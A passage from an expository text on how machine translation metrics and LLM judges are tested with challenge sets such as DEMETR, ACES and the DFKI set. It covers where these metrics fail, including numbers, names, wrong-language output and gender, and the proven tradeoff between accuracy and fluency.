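A pass shows only that the incorrect translation scored lower, not how much lower. The amount matters because a system's final score is an average over many passages. A metric that deducts a tiny amount for a wrong number and a large amount for a missing capital letter can pass every item of both kinds and still rank the systems badly.

*DEMETR* (Karpinska, Raj and colleagues, 2022) measures both how often a metric passes and how heavily it penalises errors. Its 31,000 items are translations into English from ten source languages. The researchers took Google translations, corrected the serious faults, and then introduced exactly one error into each. They used 35 kinds of change and graded them as minor, major or critical, apart from a few baselines such as an unrelated sentence. Critical errors include "pleasure" for "pain" in a sentence about medication, and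 1997 for 1979 as the year a consulate opened. People checked every item, which makes DEMETR cleaner than ACES, but it covers fewer languages and only sentences of 15 to 25 words.

The researchers tested 14 metrics. The table gives the percentage of items that each of five metrics passed. COMET and COMET-QE are the 2021 versions. The last column includes the baselines.

| Metric | Critical | Major | Minor | All |
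|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 80.3 | 83.4 | 72.5 | 78.7 |
| chrF | 91.1 | 90.9 | 81.2 | 87.5 |
| BERTScore | 98.1 | 96.2 | 98.5 | 98.1 |
| COMET | 96.2 | 93.0 | 93.5 | 94.8 |
| COMET-QE | 84.5 | 76.7 | 89.9 | 85.2 |

These figures look much better than the ACES results. BERTScore passes 98 per cent of DEMETR's items but only about 45 per cent of the overtranslation items in ACES. This is largely because the two translations in each DEMETR item are identical apart from the error, so any drop in the score is enough for a pass. In many ACES items, the drop also has to outweigh a difference in wording. Real systems word their translations differently, so a high pass rate on DEMETR is a minimum requirement for a metric rather than strong evidence of its quality.

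COMET-QE didn't always meet that requirement. When the incorrect translation was a sentence unrelated to the source, COMET-QE passed about half the items, no better than chance. It also scored translations higher without their final full stop in 88 per cent of cases. PRISM-QE, the other reference-free metric in the study, passed 97.6 per cent of all items, so a metric doesn't need a reference to do well on this test.

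To compare penalties between metrics with different scales, Karpinska and colleagues divide each drop by the drop that an empty translation causes:

z = (score of good − score of incorrect) / (score of good − score of empty)

The value z is the drop in score caused by an error, divided by the drop caused by an empty output. For BERTScore, the average z was 0.044 for a wrong number, 0.067 for a pronoun of the wrong gender, and 0.33 for putting the whole sentence in lower case. The researchers classed the first two as critical errors and the third as minor. Yet on average, putting a sentence in lower case reduced BERTScore about seven and a half times as much as a wrong number did.

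Such a ratio can change a ranking. Suppose that one system omits capitals in one sentence in ten and makes no other errors, while another gets a number wrong in seven sentences out of ten. On these averages, the first system loses 0.033 per sentence and the second 0.031, so BERTScore would rank the second slightly higher. The human schemes described earlier would rank the first higher, since those with a critical level count one critical error as 25 to 100 minor ones. The comparison is a little unfair to BERTScore, because lower-casing can change several words in a sentence and a wrong number changes only one. The researchers also call z a rough estimate, since it depends on how much a metric penalizes an empty translation, but the gap between the two kinds of error is wide enough to allow for considerable inaccuracy.

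The other metrics that use language models have similar problems. Their z for a wrong number ranged from 0.0038 to 0.07, and for a word repeated four times from 0.086 to 0.72. COMET-QE penalized swapping two words (0.41) far more than negating the sentence (0.16), even though a negation is more harmful and harder to spot than swapped words, which a user would notice at once and could probably work out.

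Moghe and colleagues made a comparable measurement on ACES. They put each metric's scores on a common scale, where one unit is the spread of the middle half of that metric's scores on WMT data, and then averaged the difference between the good and the incorrect translation. The results largely agreed with the pass rates, except for how GEMBA-MQM handled omissions. This 2023 LLM judge, which has a GPT model mark errors, passed only 64 per cent of the omission items, against 96 per cent for CometKiwi, but its average penalty for an omission was 1.13 units, against 0.62 for CometKiwi. This is probably because GEMBA-MQM often gave both translations the same score, which counts as a failure, but took off a lot when it did mark an error.

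CometKiwi is the safer choice for noticing omissions when picking the better of two versions of a sentence. GEMBA-MQM might serve as well or better for comparing systems over a large test set, where its occasional large penalties still show up in the average. Which errors look difficult also depends on whether we measure how often metrics rank the correct translation first or how large their average penalty is. Metrics usually ranked the correct translation first on items about pronouns and linking words, and did so more often than on the other mistranslation items. But the margin was small, and their average penalties for these errors were the smallest of the three groups.

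### Errors that real systems made

An artificial error may be one that no modern translation system would make. Few systems would replace "Madonna" with "Garza", for example, and if none do, a metric's failure to penalize that error does no harm. The challenge set from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) avoids this problem by using real system output. Avramidis and Macketanz (2022), in *Linguistically Motivated Evaluation of Machine Translation Metrics based on a Challenge Set*, took its 19,347 items between German and English from the output of 145 systems that had entered WMT from 2018 to 2021.

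The researchers began with source sentences that linguists had written to test more than 100 phenomena, such as idioms, false friends and verb tenses. Handwritten rules, with human supervision, sorted the systems' translations of each sentence into correct and incorrect. For each test item, the researchers picked two correct translations and an incorrect one at random. One correct translation serves as the reference, and the metric has to score the other correct one above the incorrect one. The errors are genuine because translation systems made them, but the comparison is less controlled than in DEMETR. The two translations being scored may differ in several ways, so a metric can pass or fail for reasons unrelated to the phenomenon.

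The next table sets the 2022 ACES-Score of eight metrics beside the percentage of German-to-English DFKI items that they passed.

| Metric | ACES-Score | DFKI items passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| KG-BERTScore | 17.5 | 70 |
| MetricX | 17.2 | 82 |
| CometKiwi | 16.9 | 78 |
| COMET-22 | 16.4 | 84 |
| YiSi-1 | 11.5 | 85 |
| BERTScore | 10.6 | 84 |
| chrF | 3.7 | 75 |
| BLEU | −2.7 | 70 |

KG-BERTScore, the winner on ACES, does no better than BLEU here, while YiSi-1, which ranked fourteenth of 24 on ACES, comes first. KG-BERTScore also scored lowest of all the metrics on names and technical terms, at 55 per cent, although one might expect a knowledge graph to help with those. A developer who chose a metric by its total score on one challenge set could easily end up with one that does poorly on the other.

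Part of the disagreement comes from what the sets contain. Verb tense, aspect and mood make up 45 per cent of the German-to-English DFKI items, while most of ACES consists of mistranslations of other kinds. Users can't infer from either mixture how often an error occurs in practice, because the builders decided how many items of each kind to include. An overall pass rate is therefore another weighted score, and its weights depend on which test sentences the builders had.

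The two test sets agree more closely on individual error types than on overall scores. On the DFKI set, the metrics were best at negation, where they passed 86 per cent of items both into English and into German. They were weak on names and technical terms, passing 67 per cent into English and 59 per cent into German, and units of measurement were among the hardest phenomena. In ACES, the items on names, numbers, dates, units and nonsense words had an average τ of 0.242, equivalent to a pass rate of 62 per cent, the lowest of the three mistranslation groups. The two teams used different sentences, and one used mostly artificial errors while the other used real ones, so the metrics' trouble with names and units is unlikely to come merely from how the items were constructed. This weakness is serious because it includes errors such as "50 mg" for "5 mg".

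Avramidis, Manakhimova and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the state-of-the-art Machine Translation Metrics from a Linguistic Perspective*, repeated the test with the following year's metrics and added 1,727 items from English into Russian. The best metric now depended on the language direction. Cometoid22-wmt23, a reference-free metric trained to imitate COMET's scores, did best from German into English, passing 83 per cent of the items, but ranked only sixteenth of 33 on ACES that year. A version of MetricX-23 did best from English into German and into Russian. From English into German, most metrics passed about half of the items on names and terms, roughly what guessing would achieve, but BLEURT, an older trained metric, passed 80 per cent. BLEURT wasn't the best metric overall in any of the three directions, so someone choosing by total score would have missed the best metric for catching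 wrong names.

### LLM judges and newer metrics

All these results are for metrics from 2023 or earlier, and they are least informative about today's LLM judges. Moghe and colleagues prompted three language models for a score from 0 to 100. With a reference, an early GPT model got an ACES-Score of −0.02, below chrF's 3.7. Two small open models did worse: Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters got −16.9, and a version of Flan-T5 with 3 billion got −13.2. Without a reference, Llama 2 improved slightly to −16.1, while the other two models' scores fell.

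Even at the time, these scores partly reflected the rule on ties. The GPT model produced only seven different scores across ACES, so it must often have given both translations the same score. A judge that gave finer-grained scores or compared the two translations directly might have done considerably better with the same knowledge of languages. The researchers also asked the models to choose between two translations, but the models tended to copy out both texts after naming one, which made the answers hard to interpret. Current models are far more capable, and an LLM judge led WMT's 2026 comparison with human raters, so the 2023 scores are a poor guide to what such a judge would miss now.

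WMT's yearly comparison still includes challenge sets. For 2026, WMT invited researchers to submit new ones for three tasks: marking errors, predicting quality scores and recognizing passages without errors. It named ACES as an example. New sets have an advantage over old ones when the metric is a large language model, because the model may have seen the old sentences in training. Moghe and colleagues point out this risk for ACES, which draws on public collections of sentences. A model that had already seen the right translation of a sentence could pass an item by recalling it, and might still miss the same error in a new text.

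## Why do metrics miss the errors they miss?

A metric can miss an error because its input lacks the information that would reveal the error, or because it gives that information too little weight. The German sentence shows that the baker is a woman, and COMET-22 takes that sentence as input but BERTScore does not. Moghe and colleagues used ACES to measure how much difference this makes.

### Little use of the source

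In 1,000 of the ACES items like the baker example, a woman does a job usually associated with men, and in another 1,000 a man does. A metric that ignores the source will favour the same word, "female" or "male", in both groups, so its two pass rates should add up to about 100 per cent. A metric that always followed the source would total 200 per cent.

| Metric | Compares the output with | Woman (% passed) | Man (% passed) | Sum |
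|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | Reference | 19.3 | 80.9 | 100.2 |
| MetricX-23 | Reference | 6.8 | 93.5 | 100.3 |
| UniTE | Source and reference | 5.5 | 96.7 | 102.2 |
| COMET-22 | Source and reference | 97.0 | 68.7 | 165.7 |
| XCOMET-Ensemble | Source and reference | 92.6 | 96.1 | 188.7 |
| CometKiwi | Source | 99.5 | 72.0 | 171.5 |
| XCOMET-QE-Ensemble | Source | 96.5 | 95.6 | 192.1 |

The sums for BERTScore and MetricX-23 are expected, because neither metric receives the source. UniTE does receive it but scores almost as if it didn't. COMET-22 makes some use of the source, but it also leans towards "female". For jobs associated with women, it passed every item about a woman and only 19 per cent of those about a man. XCOMET-Ensemble, which combines several trained models, comes close to the reference-free metrics, so a metric can use a reference without neglecting the source.

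Metrics that ignore the source favor one reading of an ambiguous word rather than guessing at random. The English word "since" can mean "because" or "from the time when", and ACES has 106 items for each meaning in which only the source shows which one is correct. MetricX-23 always chose the time meaning, so it passed all 106 items about time and failed all 106 about causes. Its average τ over the two groups is 0, the score expected from random guessing.

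Moghe and colleagues found further evidence inside COMET-22. They used the links that the model forms between words to guess where the error was in each incorrect translation. They counted only exact matches and graded the guesses by F1, which combines the share of flagged passages that are real errors with the share of real errors that were flagged. Links to the reference gave an F1 of 26.2 out of 100, and links to the source gave 4. Using both gave 26.9, so the source added almost nothing.

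Training may explain why these metrics make so little use of the source text. A good reference contains nearly everything a metric needs to predict a human rating, and comparing two texts in the same language is easier than comparing texts in different languages. A model can therefore do well on most of its training examples without learning much about the source, and fail only when the reference leaves something out.

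### A reward for the reference's own words

Trained metrics still give higher scores to translations that share words with the reference, although developers designed them to measure more than that. One ACES item has a French source about amateur voice actors. The German reference calls them "Amateursynchronsprecher", while the incorrect translation has "Amateur-Doubling-Schauspieler", which carries over part of the French word. The good translation uses the reference's word in one version of the item and a synonym, "Amateur-Synchron-Schauspieler", in the other.

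A metric that measured only meaning should do about equally well on both versions. On untranslated words like this one, the reference-free metrics did, but the reference-based metrics' average τ was 0.43 lower with the synonym. They failed over 20 more items in every hundred only because the correct translation used a different word from the reference. The drop in τ was 0.32 for overly literal translations and 0.21 for invented words.

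Moghe and colleagues also tested incorrect translations that reuse most of the reference's words but rearrange them so that the meaning changes. The reference-based metrics averaged a τ of only 0.05 on these items, which corresponds to passing 52 per cent of them. The reference-free metrics averaged 0.24, or 62 per cent. Results varied widely within both groups, and 62 per cent is still poor, so overlap with the reference explains only part of the difficulty.

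### Traits of the underlying language model

Most trained metrics start from a multilingual language model, which tends to give sentences with the same meaning similar embeddings whatever their language. Reference-free metrics depend on this property because they have to compare a source in one language with a translation in another. But the same property makes a translation in the wrong language harder to detect.

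The extreme case is a system that returns the source untranslated. The copy has the same embedding as the source, and several reference-free metrics almost always scored it above a real translation. CometKiwi did well on these copied sentences, so its model may have kept some information about language. Most reference-based metrics also detected them easily, because a sentence in the right language is closer to the reference.

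A reference helps less when the two languages are similar, as with Catalan and Spanish. Moghe and colleagues suggest that the setup of the wrong-language items may add to the problem, because the Catalan text is a human translation and may keep the meaning better than the Spanish machine translation. If so, a metric that responds to meaning but not to language will rank the Catalan higher.

For WMT's 2025 comparison, *MSLC25* (Knowles, Larkin and Lo, 2025) tested metrics on 18 Japanese passages that a system was supposed to translate into Chinese. The metrics scored two versions of each passage, one entirely in English and one in a natural mixture of English and Chinese. CometKiwi scored the English version higher in 17 of the 18 cases, and MetricX-25 did so in 16. All the older metrics that use a reference scored the mixture higher every time. A reader who knows only Chinese would get more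 from the mixture than from English alone, though people may disagree about how good a mixed-language text is. Eighteen passages is a small sample, but coin tosses would produce a result of 17 or better only about once in 14,000 tries.

A larger base model doesn't necessarily help. CometKiwi's developers moved to two much larger models in 2023 and added training data, yet its ACES-Score fell by 1.0 with one and by 0.4 with the other. More training examples did help Cometoid22, which has three versions, each trained on more data than the last. The third version did better than the first two in almost every category, but from the first version to the third, the pass rate on wrong-language items rose only from 27 to 34 per cent.

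### Numbers and names

Embeddings may also help explain why metrics have trouble with numbers and names. The years "1979" and "1997" fit into many of the same sentences, so their embeddings tend to be similar. A wrong year may therefore change a sentence's embedding less than a clumsy rewording does.

Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, exposed this weakness by letting COMET choose translations. In this method, a translation system produces many candidate translations of one sentence. The metric compares each candidate c with a set of sampled translations s₁ to sₙ, which stand in for references, and the method picks the candidate with the highest average score:

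(1/n) × Σ m(c, sᵢ)

If a metric penalizes wrong numbers too lightly, a candidate with a wrong number can score highest. Checking the top-scoring candidates can therefore reveal errors the metric tolerates, including ones nobody thought to put in a challenge set. For translation between English and German, Amrhein and Sennrich found that COMET was not sensitive enough to differences in numbers and names. Training it on additional artificial examples didn't fully remove the problem.

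Some later metrics are much better. On the ACES items with wrong numbers, names, dates or units, or with nonsense words, the 2020 version of COMET passed 51 per cent, about as many as guessing would. MetricX-23-c, a 2023 version of MetricX, passed 88 per cent. COMET's progress is less clear, because COMET-22 passed 73 per cent in the 2022 results and 56 per cent in the 2023 results. The scores of BERTScore and CometKiwi on these items hardly changed between the two years, so WMT may have run different versions of COMET-22. The average across all the metrics tested hardly rose from its 2022 level of 62 per cent, since many of them were older or relied on overlap.

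### Catastrophic translations

WMT's 2025 comparison included serious failures by real systems. Some systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic when asked for Egyptian Arabic, a mixture of languages when asked for Bhojpuri (spoken in India and Nepal), or Serbian in Latin script when asked for Cyrillic. Lavie and colleagues classed a translation as catastrophic if a human rater gave it fewer than 10 points out of 100. They tested whether a low score from a metric, or from a second human rater, could identify the same translations.

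The table gives the F1 for five language pairs, all from English. Sentinel-src is a metric that is deliberately given only the source, without the translation.

| Rater | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian | Icelandic | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human | 98 | 78 | 86 | 46 | 13 |
| Claude 4 | 77 | 61 | 73 | 49 | 16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84 | 39 | 74 | 54 | 15 |
| CometKiwi-22 | 84 | 58 | 55 | 41 | 13 |
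| COMET-22 | 79 | 30 | 42 | 44 | 12 |
| chrF | 80 | 36 | 17 | 41 | 9 |
| Sentinel-src | 76 | 18 | 8 | 26 | 13 |

A high Arabic score can mislead, because Sentinel-src gets 76 without receiving any translation. Flagging every translation gives an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), where p is the share of translations that are catastrophic, and this equals 76 per cent when p is about 0.61. Claude 4's 77 is therefore hardly better than flagging everything, while the second human was almost always right. Serbian is a better test because catastrophic translations were rare. The two LLM judges did far better there than COMET-22, but didn't match the human.

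The second human did no better than the metrics on Russian, so the low figures there don't show that metrics are worse than people. The two raters seldom agreed on which Russian translations were catastrophic. The comparison slightly favors the metrics, because the researchers gave each one the cut-off that worked best on the same data.

The Serbian result for chrF is odd, because a text in Latin script shares hardly any characters with a Cyrillic reference, so chrF should score it near zero. Perhaps the first human rater accepted some of the Latin-script translations, in which case chrF's low scores would have produced false alarms.

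Trained metrics may do badly at detecting translations into the wrong language because their training data contain few of them. COMET-22 learned from ratings of older WMT systems, which translated into one fixed language at a time. A large language model can translate into many languages, so it can also choose the wrong one. The prompt for an LLM judge, by contrast, can name the language the user wanted.

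### Poor references

A reference-based metric also depends on the quality of the reference. Lavie and colleagues compared language pairs where human raters ranked the reference alone in first place with pairs where they ranked it well below the top. In English to Chinese, for example, it came between 11th and 13th out of 19.

The system-level agreement of YiSi-1, chrF, BLEU and BERTScore with human raters was 0.15 to 0.16 lower on the pairs with poor references. COMET-22's agreement fell by only 0.04. Agreement rose for several reference-free judges, including two small language models, Command R7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which each rose by 0.20.

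Reference-free judges don't use the reference, so their gains must come from other differences between the two groups of language pairs. The pairs with poor references were English to Russian, English to Chinese and Czech to German, while the other group included Icelandic and Estonian, which small language models probably handle less well. These differences make the exact size of the overlap metrics' loss uncertain, but those metrics lost agreement on the same pairs where many reference-free judges gained it.

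### Fluent, repetitive and missing text

Reference-free metrics can fail in a different way, by giving high scores to text that reads well but doesn't translate the source. Lavie and colleagues describe CoDrift, a 2025 challenge set of 3,326 items in three language pairs. Its builders used a large language model to write translations that begin faithfully and then drift into fluent but irrelevant text. They varied the length of the added text and how close it stayed to the topic. CometKiwi and MetricX often gave these translations high scores.

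Knowles and colleagues tested the metrics on output from a Japanese-to-Chinese translation system at several early stages of its training. The earliest version produced almost nothing but repetitive nonsense, yet a metric called UvA-MT scored it about as high as good systems in that year's competition. UvA-MT scores a translation by how probable its words are according to a language model, so it probably failed because repeated words are easy to predict.

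MetricX-25 gave empty outputs scores around the middle of its usual range, though a simple program could catch them without any metric. The LLM judge mr7.2.1 gave some of them scores in the top half of its range, although it had scored the mixed-language text above plain English in all 18 cases. It correctly gave its lowest score when the source was empty and the output wasn't. Knowles and colleagues used only 40 short and long texts for these tests, so the results suggest faults to look for but don't show how common those faults are.

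### Gender and less common languages

Some scoring errors reflect patterns in a model's training data. *Watching the Watchers* (2024) found that reference-free metrics tend to score masculine translations higher even when the source leaves gender open. GAMBIT+, another of the 2025 challenge sets that Lavie and colleagues describe, tests this on a large scale. It contains English, Turkish and Finnish sentences about occupations, each with a masculine and a feminine translation into each of 11 languages. The source supports both translations equally, so they should score almost the same.

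All the metrics in the analysis scored masculine and feminine versions differently, and the differences were statistically significant. Most favoured the masculine version overall, but often scored the feminine one higher for jobs such as nursing, midwifery and cleaning. The average normalized gap was over 100 per cent for UvA-MT and over 70 per cent for rankedCOMET, compared with less than 4 per cent for the Polycand metrics. RankedCOMET and Polycand both belong to the COMET family, so the size of the bias varies within the family. However, some of rankedCOMET's gap may come from converting COMET's scores into ranks, which can turn small differences into large ones.

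Metrics also do worse in languages that appear rarely in their training data. The SSA-MTE challenge set has about 12,800 human ratings of how well translations preserve meaning, for 11 language pairs involving sub-Saharan African languages. Most metrics had a correlation below 0.4 with the human ratings. For Portuguese to Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique, the correlation was only about 0.1. MetricX-25, the strongest trained metric submitted, did no better than chrF, which needs no training data.

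### How far the weaknesses overlap

Because these weaknesses have different causes, two metrics may miss some of the same errors and differ on others. UniTE has a reference-only version and a source-only version, which makes it easier to see what each input contributes. The table shows the percentage of ACES items that each version passed in 2022.

| Error type | Reference only | Source only |
|---|---|---|
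| Untranslated | 71 | 19 |
| Undertranslation | 70 | 77 |
| Mistranslation | 77 | 80 |
| Wrong language | 31 | 29 |

The reference-only version catches most of the untranslated text that the source-only version misses. The source-only version does better on items about women in jobs associated with men, passing 99 per cent of them, while the version with both inputs passes 5.5 per cent. But both single-input versions fail about 70 per cent of the wrong-language items, probably because they use the same kind of language model, which separates meaning from language. So if two such metrics both rate a translation as good, that is weak evidence that it is in the right language.

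## Can one score measure both accuracy and fluency?

Better training data or a stronger language model could fix many of these weaknesses. But even a metric without them would have a problem if making a translation more accurate sometimes makes it less fluent. When one translation is more accurate and another is more fluent, a single score can rank only one of them first. Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* that such conflicts between accuracy and fluency are practically unavoidable, and they support this with a mathematical proof, an experiment and human ratings.

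Translating the German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett" can force a choice between accuracy and fluency. "My teacher is nice" is natural English but omits that the teacher is a woman, while "My female teacher is nice" includes this but sounds odd. Japanese honorifics cause a similar problem, because a fully accurate English translation would have to spell out the social relation between the speakers. In a longer text, the translator can write "teacher" and use "she" in the next sentence to show that the teacher is a woman.

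### Accuracy and naturalness as numbers

The proof needs a number for each quality. Flamich and colleagues define a system's accuracy as its average closeness in meaning to a reference, to the source, or to both. If Δ is a metric's distance between a translation and whatever it is compared with, then

accuracy = −(average of Δ over all translations).

This definition covers BLEU, COMET and CometKiwi alike, although trained metrics such as COMET also reward fluency to some extent.

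Naturalness, which here takes the place of fluency, belongs to everything a system writes and not to any one sentence. Let Q be the distribution of the system's output, meaning how often it produces each possible text, and let R be the same for text that people wrote in the target language. With D as a measure of the distance between two distributions,

naturalness = −D(Q, R).

The highest possible value is 0, which a system reaches only if its output has exactly the same distribution as real text. A system that ignored the source and returned random sentences from German newspapers could be perfectly natural by this definition but useless for translation.

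The idea comes from work on restoring damaged images. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017) measures how natural restored images look by how well the best possible judge could tell them from real ones. If the judge sees real and restored images equally often, the chance of a right answer is 1/2 + d/2, where d is the total variation distance between the distributions of real and restored images. When d = 0, this chance is 1/2, so the judge can do no better than guess.

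The tradeoff curve A(N) is the best accuracy that any system can reach while keeping its naturalness at N or above:

A(N) = the maximum accuracy among systems with naturalness ≥ N.

German has no everyday neutral word for "teacher", so a translator of "The teacher is nice" must choose between "Lehrerin" (a woman) and "Lehrer" (a man). Suppose, for illustration, that "Lehrerin" appears in 60 per cent of such sentences in both the references and original German text, and that the source never gives a clue to the teacher's gender. Accuracy is the share of sentences in which the system's word matches the reference. If the system writes "Lehrerin" in a share q of sentences, its accuracy is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), or 0.4 + 0.2q, and its total variation distance from original German text is |q − 0.6|.

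| Minimum naturalness N | Best choice of q | Best accuracy A(N) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0.52 |
| −0.2 | 80% | 0.56 |
| −0.4 | 100% | 0.60 |

The most accurate system always writes "Lehrerin", because that guess is more likely to be right. But its German then never includes the male form, "Lehrer", and a judge who saw one word at a time could tell its output from real text 70 per cent of the time. To match the mixture in real text, the system has to guess "Lehrer" in 40 per cent of the sentences, and it will often guess wrong.

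### Why the curve cannot rise

The first part of the theorem is that A(N) can never rise as N rises, because a stricter requirement leaves fewer systems to choose from. In the example, every system that qualifies at N = −0.2 also qualifies at N = −0.4, so the most accurate system at −0.4 must be at least as accurate as the most accurate one at −0.2.

The curve is also concave, which means that it never dips below a straight line between two of its points. This part requires D to be convex: mixing two outputs must never put them further from real text than the average of their two distances. To prove it, take the most accurate systems at two levels of naturalness, N₀ and N₁, and let a weighted coin decide which one translates each sentence. The accuracy of this mixed system is exactly the weighted average of the two accuracies, and its naturalness is at least the weighted average of the two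 levels. The best system at that level must do at least as well as the mixed one, so for any weight λ between 0 and 1,

A(λN₀ + (1 − λ)N₁) ≥ λA(N₀) + (1 − λ)A(N₁).

On a concave curve, each further step towards perfect naturalness lowers accuracy by at least as much as the step before. Likewise, the last gains in accuracy reduce naturalness the most.

### What the proof assumes

The theorem alone doesn't establish a tradeoff, because a curve that never rises may still be flat, in which case greater naturalness doesn't reduce accuracy. To establish one, Flamich and colleagues also argue that the most accurate system is perfectly natural only if its output happens to have the same distribution as R, which they consider exceedingly unlikely.

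Evaluators could remove the tradeoff by taking the accurate system's own output as the standard R. In the invented case, natural German would then be German in which every teacher is a woman. Flamich and colleagues reject this choice because the standard for natural English would then differ between translations from German and translations from Japanese. Their objection seems right for most readers, who want English that reads like other English. Evaluators still have to choose R, and the standard for a contract will differ from the standard for a novel.

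A less extreme choice is to take R from human translations, but the researchers prove that a conflict remains. If a source can have more than one translation, no accuracy metric can guarantee that the most accurate system matches the human distribution once the data change slightly.

The argument is weaker when several systems tie for the highest accuracy. Suppose the metric in the invented case accepted both "Lehrer" and "Lehrerin" as equally right, since the English doesn't say which is meant. Every value of q would then give full accuracy, and a system could copy the natural 60 to 40 mixture without losing any. For such ties, Blau and Michaeli prove only that at least one of the most accurate systems is unnatural, so another may be perfectly natural. The tradeoff in the invented case comes from scoring against one reference when two answers are right. "Meine Lehrerin ist nett" is a better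 example because the German specifies the teacher's sex and the natural English translation leaves it out.

The theorem also doesn't imply that any particular sentence must sacrifice one quality for the other, because naturalness is a property of a whole body of text. "We don't speak Italian" is both accurate and natural. Even "My female teacher is nice" is a possible English sentence. In this theory, the phrase "female teacher" becomes a fault when a system writes it far more often than English speakers do.

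The proof also doesn't show how large the tradeoff between accuracy and fluency is. Flamich and colleagues expect it to be small between similar languages such as Spanish and Catalan, and larger between German and Japanese. Even if the proof is correct, a buyer could find the tradeoff too small to matter.

### An experiment with 1,024 candidates

Nobody can search all possible translation systems for the best one, so the researchers approximated the curve. They had Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash write 1,024 German translations of each sentence in the WMT 2024 English-to-German test. They measured accuracy with chrF in one version of the experiment and COMET in the other.

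They measured naturalness by the log-perplexity of a text under a small language model, Gemma 2. This is the average of −log(probability) over the words, or pieces of words, in the text, so it is low when the model predicts the text well. Their standard was 20,000 entries from a collection of German news. These entries had a lower log-perplexity than the output of every system they examined, so a lower log-perplexity always meant a system was closer to the standard.

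They then chose, for each sentence, the candidate with the highest value of

accuracy score − β × log-perplexity,

and averaged both measures over the test. A β near zero selects for accuracy and a large β for predictability. Repeating the choice for values of β from 0.0001 to 10,000 traced out a curve that fell and was concave, as the theorem predicts.

The shape is weaker support than it looks, because this method of choosing produces it whatever the candidates are like. Let a₁ and n₁ be the average accuracy and naturalness of the choices at β₁, and a₂ and n₂ those at a larger value, β₂. Each set of choices is the best for its own β, so

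a₁ + β₁n₁ ≥ a₂ + β₁n₂ and a₂ + β₂n₂ ≥ a₁ + β₂n₁.

Adding the two inequalities gives (β₂ − β₁)(n₂ − n₁) ≥ 0, so naturalness can't fall as β grows. The first inequality then implies that accuracy can't rise. The experiment shows that the same candidates weren't best on both measures, since the curve would otherwise have been a single point. But with 1,024 candidates and two imperfect measures, the top candidate on one would rarely be the top candidate on the other, even if true accuracy and true naturalness always rose together.

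All the systems in WMT's 2024 competition fell below the curve, and those that human raters judged best were closest to it. The researchers acknowledge that the curve is too optimistic, because the method picks each translation after comparing the candidates with the reference, which a real system never sees.

Log-perplexity is also a rough stand-in for naturalness. Two very different bodies of text can have the same average log-perplexity, which makes the measured distance between them zero. A system can also lower its log-perplexity by writing repetitive, predictable text, the weakness that misled UvA-MT in the 2025 tests. Language models may also produce unnatural text themselves. *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) found that text written by such models resembles translated text in every language tested, and more so outside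 English. A model with this tendency might assign too low a log-perplexity to German that sounds translated.

### What human ratings show

Human ratings avoid the problems of log-perplexity. Flamich and colleagues divided the MQM penalties from WMT's 2024 competition into accuracy and fluency points and plotted each system's two totals. Accuracy and fluency improved together among the weaker systems but diverged among the best, most clearly in translation from English into German and from Japanese into Chinese. Unbabel's system, which its developers had tuned to COMET, was strong on accuracy but less so on fluency.

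This pattern fits the theory, since a poor system has room to improve in both accuracy and fluency and one near the limit doesn't. But part of the pattern also has a simpler explanation. The best systems have similar penalty totals, and of two systems with the same total, the one with fewer penalty points for accuracy must have more for fluency. The plots can't separate this arithmetic from a real limit, because nobody can calculate the tradeoff curve for human ratings.

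*Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation* (Lim, Vylomova and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern among translations of single sentences. The table shows three German versions of "I issued you a refund of the book." Each human rating is 25 minus the MQM penalties, so 25 is a perfect score.

| Translation | Accuracy | Fluency | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ich gab Ihnen eine Rückerstattung des Buches. | 23.0 | 25.0 | 48.0 |
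| Ich habe Ihnen eine Rückerstattung des Buches ausgestellt. | 24.3 | 24.7 | 49.0 |
| Ich stellte Ihnen eine Rückerstattung des Buches aus. | 25.0 | 23.0 | 48.0 |

"Gab" means "gave", which is less exact than "issued", while "stellte ... aus" uses a past tense that German speakers mostly keep for formal writing. The two translations get the same total score, although the one with "gab" would suit a friendly chat and the one with "stellte ... aus" a formal record.

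Across the WMT data as a whole, accuracy and fluency had a positive correlation of 0.39. But among translations of the same sentence, most of the correlations were negative. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. It can arise here because some sentences are easier to translate than others. An easy sentence tends to get translations that are both accurate and fluent, so the two qualities rise together across sentences even if they conflict among translations of any one sentence. A system has to choose among translations of the same sentence, so the negative correlations matter more for its design.

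Many translations show no conflict between accuracy and fluency. In the WMT data, 58 per cent had the maximum rating for accuracy and 56 per cent had the maximum for fluency. Lim and colleagues also repeated the analysis using a translation model's probabilities instead of human ratings. They found tradeoffs again, but the strong tradeoffs were in different sentences. This is another reason to be cautious about log-perplexity, which also relies on a model's probabilities.

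Accuracy and fluency seem to conflict only weakly in published fiction. Griebel and Underwood (2026), in *Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation*, studied 130,486 paragraphs from 106 novels. They measured accuracy with CometKiwi and naturalness with a program that distinguishes original from translated English by its grammatical patterns. After they allowed for paragraph length, the correlation between the two scores was −0.08 for human translations, −0.05 for Google Translate and +0.01 for TranslateGemma, a translation model from Google. However, these correlations compare different paragraphs, so Simpson's paradox can hide a conflict, and the program's standard for natural English comes from novels published between 1800 and 1930.

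### How often the two rankings disagree

In five sets of MQM ratings from WMT, Shayegh and colleagues counted how often ranking systems by accuracy gives a different order from ranking them by fluency.

| Test | Pairs of systems | Pairs in different order | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German 2023 | 66 | 17 | 26% |
| Chinese–English 2023 | 105 | 35 | 33% |
| English–German 2024 | 136 | 38 | 28% |
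| English–Spanish 2024 | 78 | 23 | 29% |
| Japanese–Chinese 2024 | 78 | 20 | 26% |

When the accuracy and fluency rankings order a pair differently, no metric can agree with both. In the 2024 English-to-German test, for example, a metric that reproduced the accuracy ranking perfectly would match the fluency ranking on only 72 per cent of all pairs.

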